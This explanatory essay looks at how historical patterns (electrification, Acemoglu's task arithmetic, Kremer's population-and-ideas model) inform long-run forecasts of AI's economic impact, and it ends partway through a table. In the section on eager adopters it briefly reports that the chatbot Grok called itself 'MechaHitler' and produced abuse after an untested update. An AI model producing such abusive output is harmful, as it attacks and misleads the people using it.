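# Whether the future will resemble the past: historical patterns and long-run forecasts of AI

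## What it means to say the future will resemble the past

Long-run forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how much and how fast AI will change the world economy and human life over the coming decades. Because no one has data from those decades, every forecaster works from some pattern in the past, such as the spread of earlier machines, the growth of production since people began farming, or the recent progress of AI systems. Forecasters who start from different patterns make very different predictions about the century.

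Projecting gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, along three paths from 2026 to 2100 gives a rough idea of the difference. All three paths assume that it now grows at 3% a year, which is close to its recent pace.

| Growth of gross world product | Output in 2100, as a multiple of output in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fades steadily from 3% a year to zero | about 3 |
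| 3% a year throughout | about 9 |
| 3% a year until 2060, then 30% a year | about 99,000 |

None of these paths is anyone's forecast. They differ so widely because growth compounds. Exponential growth, at a constant percentage rate *g*, multiplies output by (1 + *g*)ⁿ over *n* years, and the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Output doubles about every 23 years at 3% and about every 2.6 years at 30%, a rate that researchers in this field call explosive growth. The forty years after 2060 contain fewer than two doublings at the slower rate and about fifteen at the faster one. Delaying the jump from 2060 to 2080 reduces the multiple from about 99,000 to about 940.

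Four views dominate the debate over which path to expect. On the normal-technology view, AI will change society at the same pace and through the same channels as earlier general-purpose technologies, which are technologies used across most of the economy, such as electricity. On the acceleration view, growth rates have risen over the long run of history, and AI could resume that pattern. On the slowdown view, growth will fall because ideas, people or resources run short. On the self-improvement view, AI that can do AI research will break from past trends. People who hold the first three views all cite history as support, even though they expect very different futures. Two old ideas from philosophy explain how they can all do so.

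### Hume's circle and Goodman's emeralds

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, why should people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did? He recognized demonstrative arguments and arguments from experience. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, shows that denying its conclusion leads to a contradiction. It can't prove that nature will stay the same, because people can imagine nature changing without contradiction, for instance snow that tastes of salt or trees that flourish in December. Arguments from experience already depend on the assumption that "the future will be conformable to the past", so using them to prove that assumption is "evidently going in a circle".

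Even if trends have usually continued, that is a fact about the past, and using it to predict the next century assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the principle in dispute. Hume still thought people should learn from experience, whose authority he said only "a fool or madman" would dispute. His argument applies equally to all four views, so it favours none of them. A forecaster who expects 3% growth to continue is making an inference, just as one who expects 30% is, and cannot present the 3% forecast as free of assumptions.

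Hume also observed that all reasoning from experience relies on similarity, since people expect like effects from causes that look alike. He saw that similarity is a loose guide. Nothing is more alike than eggs, he remarked, yet no one expects them all to taste the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, thought the real problem was this looseness, because nobody had supplied a rule for telling which regularities to project onto new cases. He had little patience with the demand for a proof that induction works. He argued that rules of inference, in both logic and inductive reasoning, are justified by agreeing with the particular inferences people accept, and that those inferences are justified by agreeing with the rules. But a rule for induction would have to explain why one piece of copper conducting electricity gives some reason to think other pieces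 will, while one man in a lecture room being a third son gives no reason to think the other men there are.

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how deep the trouble went. Fix some date *t*. A thing is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Now suppose that *t* has arrived and every emerald examined so far was green. Each of those emeralds was also grue, so they support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis implies that the next emerald dug up will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

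Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out for mentioning a date, because whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Suppose a speaker grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. That speaker would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman accepted that sensible people project green, but he argued that their observations don't determine that choice. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that are fit for projection from those that are not.

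The last two rows of the table above have the same structure as the emerald example. They agree on every figure up to 2060, so an economist in 2059 with perfect statistics could not tell them apart from past growth. Most people will find "3% until 2060, then 30%" the contrived description, and it is if there is no reason to expect a jump. But if somebody offers a cause that would take effect at about that date, the description is no longer contrived, and the argument is then about the cause rather than the growth figures.

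*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a dispute between two forecasters over the same record of technological history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. In the usual S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is the present level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the rate while *y* is still tiny. The growth rate is still 99% of *r* at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of *r* at 10%. With noisy data, nobody could tell such a curve from an exponential until growth was well under way. Kurzweil grants that each single technology levels off, but holds that a steeper one follows it, so overall growth stays exponential. He thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling will take.

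Modis's record shows how hard ceilings are to estimate. He used internet adoption in the early 2000s to estimate that use would settle at about 72%, a figure he offered as a rough notion. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising. A share of the population cannot exceed 100%, but world output has no known maximum, so an S-curve for the economy depends on a guess about the ceiling, *K*, that early data can hardly correct.

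### Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters face the same riddle when they choose a reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare a new one. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes how the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies does not avoid the problem, because Hájek argues that this subjectivist interpretation has its own version of it.

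The choice of reference class matters so much because there is good evidence for using one. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year's work, he asked the members how long the rest would take, and their answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years. The team's estimate was an inside view, a forecast from its own plan and progress, while the expert's figures gave an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases.

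Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. But Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast for his own textbook project a fluke, and he recommends the method on the condition that "the reference class is properly chosen". That choice was easy for the textbook because other curriculum teams had done nearly the same job. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recommends the method for large projects but adds that it may fail to predict outcomes with no historical precedent.

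People disagree about which class of past cases AI belongs to. One candidate is electricity. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on general-purpose technologies and military power, describes the comparison as "now standard" among social scientists, policymakers and machine-learning experts. A forecaster who adopts it looks up how long electricity took to change factories and homes, and expects AI to take a similar amount of time.

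AI could also be compared to the agricultural revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) classes electricity as an ordinary technological revolution and reserves the term "production revolutions" for the agricultural and industrial ones, arguing that no single technology changed human welfare as broadly as the industrial revolution did. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar distinction in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He argues that most innovations, even writing and computers, arrive within an era of growth and do not change its growth rate, while a very few, including those that led to farming and industry, did change the rate. He infers that another such change could happen. A forecaster who puts AI in this class has no reason to expect the growth rates of the last century to continue.

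The remaining possibility is that nothing in the past is comparable to AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) contrasts the view that AI is a normal technology with the belief that models will build better models, in a cycle without historical precedent. He notes that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets. If that belief is right, forecasters have no record to consult and must take the inside view, reasoning from causes.

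The comparisons with electricity and with farming are both outside views, yet they lead to different forecasts, so "the outside view" should not be treated as the name of the cautious position. The comparison with farming also rests on very few cases. Brian Holtz, commenting on a model of such transitions on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that two transitions in all of human history hardly establish that there is a series, let alone one that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that, for much the same reason, one cannot assume the present growth rate will last either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Both are right, since two cases are weak evidence for a law of transitions, but that weakness is not evidence that growth will stay constant.

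*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools can help an insurer with thousands of policyholders, but they offer little help in forecasting the transition to advanced AI, which will happen at most once.

Some forecasters have tried to use as little history as possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) and finds that most of them take the inside view. As an outside check, it describes Tom Davidson's method, which builds on Laplace's law of succession. In its simplest form, the law gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after *n*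 failures and no successes, and a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that at least one of the next *m* attempts will. The review reports that Davidson's method generally yields later dates than inside-view models, though the gap narrows considerably under some settings.

Those settings include what to count as an attempt, which is again a choice of reference class. Although the formula is exact, its answer depends a good deal on the year the count starts. If each year of research is one attempt and the count starts in 1956, when the field held its founding workshop at Dartmouth College, seventy failures up to 2026 give about a 51% chance of success by 2100. Starting in 2012, when the present boom in neural networks began, raises that chance to about 83%. These figures are illustrations, not Davidson's results.

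### Three choices behind every projection

Anyone who projects a trend chooses a period of history, a quantity to track, and a set of causes to treat as permanent, though forecasters seldom state all three.

Forecasters consider very different spans of time. Fisher and Severini contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately confined his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years, with Kurzweil, who begins his curve at the Big Bang. A forecaster who looks at the last fifty years will treat growth of a few percent a year as the rule, while one who looks at the last ten thousand will see it as a recent development. A longer series includes more changes of regime, but its early figures are rougher and the causes at work then are more remote from today's.

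The claim that the future will resemble the past might be about output, the growth rate of output, or the capability of AI systems, and people too readily treat evidence about one as evidence about another. The American historian Henry Adams gave an early example. Fisher and Severini relate that in 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" for technology on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. By their account, he later extended the law to thought itself and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or before. Adams needed a further argument to get from coal to thought, just as modern forecasters need one to get from the test scores of AI systems to gross world product.

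A trend lasts as long as its causes do. Fisher and Severini describe the possible futures as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, and it limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, growth stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if innovations pull ahead, each one makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini hold that disagreements of this kind cannot be about evidence alone. That seems right for disagreements about how much history to consult, which is largely a matter of judgment, but too strong for disagreements about causes, because people can observe, year by year, whether research is getting harder and how much of it machines are doing.

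### Continuity of a level, a rate or a mechanism

The word "continuity" causes confusion because it can refer to a level, a rate, or a mechanism. The level is continuous when next year's output is close to this year's. The rate is continuous when output grows by the same percentage every year, but the level still changes. At 3% a year, output is about nine times as large after 74 years. The mechanism is continuous when the same causes keep producing the numbers, which can happen even as both the level and the rate change.

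A growth rate can change even when the process behind it stays the same. Water lilies spread across a pond by the same biological process every week. While the pond is nearly empty, the area they cover grows by a constant percentage each week, but as they run out of open water, that percentage falls to zero. Holders of the slowdown view expect something similar of research and population. A constant mechanism can also push the rate up. If a larger economy produces more ideas and more ideas enlarge the economy, the result is hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times shrink. So someone who predicts a sharp break in the growth rate may expect more continuity in the underlying causes than someone who predicts 3% growth forever.

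People who hold the self-improvement view expect AI to remove causes that kept past trends in place, chiefly the need for human researchers. But they also often rely on one past trend continuing, which is progress in AI itself. A common measure of that progress is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. If, for illustration, the horizon is one working day and doubles every six months, it will reach 1,024 working days in five years, or about four years of one person's work. Such doubling is a steady trend, as is 3% annual growth in gross world product.

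The trends in AI capability and economic growth may not both continue. If AI capability keeps improving for long enough and across enough kinds of work, it leads to strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. If an economy could use any number of such workers and still grew at 3%, the reason might be slow diffusion, because people take time to adopt a technology and to change work and institutions around it, or it might be a bottleneck that more AI can't remove. A forecaster who accepts neither explanation has to expect one of the trends to end. Either AI progress flattens before it reaches strong AGI, or economic growth departs from its historical record. A forecaster who predicts either outcome can still claim to be extrapolating from the past.

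## The view that AI will follow the course of earlier technologies

Economists usually estimate that income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and is nearly 20 times as high after 150. Income departed from this path during the Depression of the 1930s and the Second World War, but later returned to it. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that since 1947 total output has grown by an average of about 3% a year and productivity by about 2%. Total output grew faster mainly because more people were working.

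Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread during this period and changed how people lived and worked, yet none of them moved growth far from 2% for long. This regularity is the best statistical support for the normal-technology view. Perhaps no single technology is large enough to change the growth of a whole economy. Or perhaps growth would have faded without a steady supply of new technologies. Holders of the slowdown view point out that it took ever more researchers to keep growth at 2%. In either case, if AI held US growth per head at 5%, let alone 30%, it would have no American precedent.

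Annual growth can stay near 2% even when a technology has a very large effect on the economy, as long as the technology spreads slowly. Suppose a technology eventually raises output by half. That would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth if it took fifty years, and about 4.1 points if it took ten. So two forecasters can agree on how much AI will eventually raise output but disagree about growth rates because they expect it to spread at different speeds.

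### From a new method to a changed economy

The fullest argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI affects society only at the end of a chain of steps, each with its own speed limit. In a slide talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the chain into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. For instance, large language models are a method, a code editor built on one is a product, and early adoption begins when individuals use such an editor to make simple apps.

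Narayanan and Kapoor agree that methods have advanced rapidly, but they doubt that the pace is as fast as it looks. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks that today's systems depend on. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later steps would still take time.

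Turning a method into a product takes longer than developing the method, because a model that passes a test may still be too unreliable to use. "AI as Normal Technology" compares two systems that improved through feedback. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. In other industries, the obstacle is often unwritten knowledge that developers have to learn sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

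Test scores leave out much of what professionals do. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single correct answer, such as preparing filings. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work.

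Early adoption is slow because people have to learn what a tool is good for and change their habits. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sum this up in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that does not mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

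The last step, adaptation, covers changes to firms, professions and laws, and it is the hardest to speed up because many parties have to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain. Institutions have good reason to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The health-software company Epic had a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it drew on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

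Product development and diffusion also depend on each other. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, and more people use it once it has improved, so a delay in either slows the other. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says this process took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and predicts the same for AI.

### Forty years of electric factories

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses electrification as its main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. According to a study by the economic historian Paul David, which the essay summarizes, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years afterwards, until about 1920.

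A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so the owner had to place each machine where a shaft could reach it. Many owners first electrified by replacing only the steam engine with a big electric motor, and they gained little. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own motors, arranged them in the order of the work, and designed buildings around the production line. No one knew in advance how best to run such a factory, so firms in many industries had to experiment. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy.

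This history shows that a technology can work well, be on sale, and still do little for productivity for a generation. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Part of the forty years went into building power stations and lines, whereas AI reaches users over existing networks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities now reach people instantly, while internet access spread gradually as prices fell. They think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, because changing habits and organizations was always the slow part. That may be right, but the forty-year figure doesn't separate the time spent installing electricity from the time spent reorganizing around it, so forecasters can't use it to determine whether AI will take forty years or fifteen.

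### What "normal" does and does not claim

The word "normal" misleads many readers into thinking that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be small, but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI would transform cognitive work as earlier technologies transformed mechanical work, over decades rather than months or years. Mounk objected that change on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal" to him. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to contrast their view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species, which acts on its own and transforms society whatever people do.

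The view is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, and they expect laws, firms and professions to influence how fast it spreads. This makes the view harder to test than a pure forecast. If governments removed most barriers to adoption and AI then spread within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had chosen a different path.

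They also claim less about the distant future than people often assume. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome, gives no probabilities and leaves out military AI. It considers a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They therefore do not forecast 2% growth to 2100, and anyone who does needs a further argument that the barriers to diffusion will last that long, or that something else will hold growth down once those barriers are gone.

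Even if AI diffuses slowly, its dangers may arrive quickly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Jobs change only as fast as organizations do, but an attacker can use AI to break into a computer system without waiting for any organization to adopt it. The harm then depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability, and on how well society has prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought the risks justified extraordinary government action.

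### Acemoglu's calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor attach no growth figure to their view. The best-known figure on the cautious side is Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of what AI would add to US output. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, measures the effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He applies a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, then

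gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate of how many tasks AI could perform or assist at all, then asks how many of those tasks firms could profitably automate within the decade. In calculating the share of tasks, he weights each one by its value in the economy.

| Step in the calculation | Acemoglu's figure |
|---|---|
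| Tasks exposed to AI | about 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate within ten years | about 23% |
| Tasks affected within ten years (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average cost saving on those tasks | about 14% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% |
| Productivity gain per year | about 0.06% |

Multiplying the rounded figures gives 0.64% instead of 0.66% because of the rounding. Acemoglu presented the main numbers to a general audience in Fortune (2024) and argued there that further gains would need far more reliable models than current language models. He also made a lower estimate, because the experiments behind the cost savings covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn, and harder tasks should yield less. Output rises more than productivity because cheaper production also attracts investment. MIT reports his published estimate as a total GDP increase of 1.1%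 to 1.6% over the ten years.

The result depends most on the 4.6%. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the same 14% saving would produce a gain of about 2.8% over the decade, more than four times Acemoglu's figure. To add a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, AI would have to cut costs by 14% on about three quarters of all tasks, or by half on about a fifth of them. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. If general models need much less custom work, the share of profitable tasks could be much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about products is a reason to doubt that the share will rise quickly.

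The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implied that the use of generative AI in August 2024 was already raising labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The upper end is comparable to the gain Acemoglu expects over an entire decade, although the range is wide and his estimate is for total factor productivity rather than labour productivity. Acemoglu's estimate therefore looks low even for someone who expects slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own expectations about labour are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists.

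Critics have objected more to what the calculation leaves out. Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies that if large gains came in years ten to fifteen, Acemoglu's paper would be misleading even if it were literally correct. The post also questions whether anyone can clearly separate "new science" from the productivity growth he estimates. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why his estimate is so much lower than other economists', beginning with the four channels through which he says AI could raise productivity. His published estimate counts two of them, automating tasks and helping people do other tasks, but omits improvements to work that machines already do and the creation of new kinds of work.

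These exclusions are reasonable in a ten-year estimate but would be serious in a forecast of the century. The formula describes a one-time saving, so after firms have made a task cheaper, productivity stays higher but that task doesn't raise it further. This is the right way to model AI if it mainly makes a limited set of existing tasks cheaper. But if AI comes to do research, each round of savings could lead to inventions that make the next round possible, and multiplying a share of tasks by a cost saving would miss most of the effect. Acemoglu assumes the first case, so his calculation can't show which of the two will happen.

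### Whether cautious or eager users set the pace

The writer Scott Alexander made the most detailed case against slow diffusion in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users, such as courts and hospitals choosing expensive prediction systems, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. In his view, people can fit language models into their work with almost no effort because the models are general and in some ways resemble humans. A lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal, and without asking her firm.

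Alexander argues that current use of AI does not fit the view that small inaccuracies will delay its adoption for decades. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours after an untested update in 2025. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

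Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count people who have used AI at all, and are weak evidence of how much they rely on it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of the doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor regard even that use as sensible, since an unreliable tool can still catch errors, and they expect malpractice law and professional rules to stop doctors from handing over their decisions to AI. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests the surveys asked about different things, so neither number is enough to establish how much doctors rely on AI.

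Eager users matter for national growth only if they account for much of the economy or can take customers from slower rivals. If firms producing 5% of output double their productivity while the rest stay the same, total output rises by only 5%. It rises much further if those firms take their competitors' customers, which can happen quickly in software but is far less likely where a regulator or a court holds everyone to the same rules. Alexander's argument is therefore strong for some industries and weak for others, and he acknowledges that factories face more barriers, especially where they would need robots and new equipment.

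Alexander's broader case rests on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, which he considers decisive. He thinks diffusion barriers hardly apply inside the laboratories, whose staff are skilled users and face little regulation. If AI speeds up AI research there, he expects it to produce systems capable enough to help remove the barriers elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation of research will increase gradually, but notes that exponential curves are also gradual and can still become very steep.

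He also disputes the limits on how fast products can be developed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, he says, so driving does not have to take decades to learn. Self-driving cars took so long because their software needed far more data than a person does, and future systems may need less. This weakens the comparison between self-driving cars and AlphaZero, because the delay had more to do with how that generation of software learned than with any limit in the outside world. The argument applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of drug testing. A better learner might need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait to see whether a treatment worked and was safe over several years.

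### A technology that could replace labour in general

A more fundamental objection than the dispute over adoption rates is that AI has no true precedent. Klein (2026), in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, a podcast interview with Narayanan, raised the possibility that AI will change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies fail. Electricity and computers replaced people in some tasks and made them more productive in others, and workers moved to the tasks that remained. Strong AGI would be able to do those remaining tasks too. If it arrived, the past two centuries of workers finding new jobs would be a poor guide, because no technology in that period had this ability.

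Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automation changes which work is valuable. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people turn to things that machines do not yet do, including jobs that do not exist today. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, while factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring and controlling machines. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. They also dispute the idea of AI that is far more intelligent than people, because they think AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. For example, they make the testable prediction that trained teams with simple tools will forecast geopolitical events about as well as AI.

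This reply is convincing as long as people remain better than AI at something valuable, or as long as laws or customers require a human, but it does not show that either condition will last. People could move into cognitive work during the Industrial Revolution because its machines could not think, whereas strong AGI would by definition be as good as people at cognitive work too. People would keep the work of supervising AI only if they decided to reserve it for themselves, or if AI systems turned out to be bad at supervising one another. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more on their view about the limits of AI than on the historical record, and that view needs its own evidence.

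A second argument for this view does not depend on people keeping an advantage over AI. Even an unlimited supply of excellent AI workers would have to wait for clinical trials, court rulings, construction and political agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that an AI system cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, so recursive self-improvement was not central to their disagreement with Alexander. Alexander replies that a sufficiently capable system could work on the obstacles directly. This seems possible for some, such as paperwork and slow product development, but others, such as a legal requirement for human approval, would change only if people agreed to change them.

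In a footnote to the same guide, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this condition had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

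In November 2026 he and Kapoor helped to found a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and that identifying a bottleneck should be only the start of an analysis. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, the next question is whether society can make trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Their position is more optimistic about change than the forty-year delay in electrification would suggest, because they think people can shorten such delays.

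The new organization also plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, starting with whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In a first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the test regularly as models improve, since the result applies only to the systems tested. Measuring self-improvement is sensible because their framework holds only until a discontinuity arrives, so it can't be used as evidence that there won't be one.

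## The view that history is a record of accelerating growth

Growth has been roughly steady at 2% or 3% a year for about the last 150 years, but people who hold the acceleration view look at the last ten thousand, during which growth rates rose from almost nothing. Around 10,000 BCE about 4 million people were alive, and the population was growing by less than 0.01% a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so total output grew roughly in line with population, and the early doublings of the world economy must have taken millennia. The doubling that ended in 2019 took only 19 years, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

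If rising growth rates are the long-run pattern, forecasters need to explain why the rates rose and why they stopped rising, and to judge whether AI could make them rise again.

### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation for accelerating growth comes from the economist Michael Kremer. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two old ideas: technology limits how many people the land can feed, and more people invent more technology.

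The first is production. Output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and land, and the amount of land is fixed, so it drops out of the formula:

output = *A* × *p*^α, and income per head = *A* × *p*^(α − 1)

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share of output, which makes α two thirds. Doubling the population without improving technology then cuts income per head by about 21%.

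The second step is the assumption, associated with Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above some level close to subsistence and shrinks when income is below it. Better technology therefore makes people richer only briefly, because population rises until income is back where it started. At that point, *p* is proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − α)). If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

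The third step concerns ideas. Two farmers can't plough with the same ox at once, but any number can use the same method of ploughing, and inventing the method costs no more if a million people will use it than if ten will. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them, so the growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is. Putting the steps together gives

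growth rate of population = (*g* / (1 − α)) × *p*

The population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population for the world, or for any group of societies that learn from each other, but not for single countries. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

The last column below shows each growth rate in Kremer's data divided by the population at the time. If the model were exactly right, that column would be constant.

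| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Population rose about 750-fold between the first row and 1960, while the values in the last column stayed within a factor of three and a half. Across 37 periods reaching back a million years, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth, and that population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster.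 This evidence doesn't rely on the shape of the world population curve.

### How rising growth turns into a date

Kremer's result is one case of a more general equation that Roodman uses. If *y* is the size of the economy, then

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. When *B* is 0, growth is exponential. When *B* is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Any *B* above 0 gives hyperbolic growth.

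Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite date. Under this equation *y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount, *B* × *s*, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero, and when *y*^(−*B*) is zero, *y* is infinite. Working out when this happens gives

years until blow-up = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

Suppose the world economy grows at 3% today and has always followed such an equation.

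| *B* | Growth passes 30% a year | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
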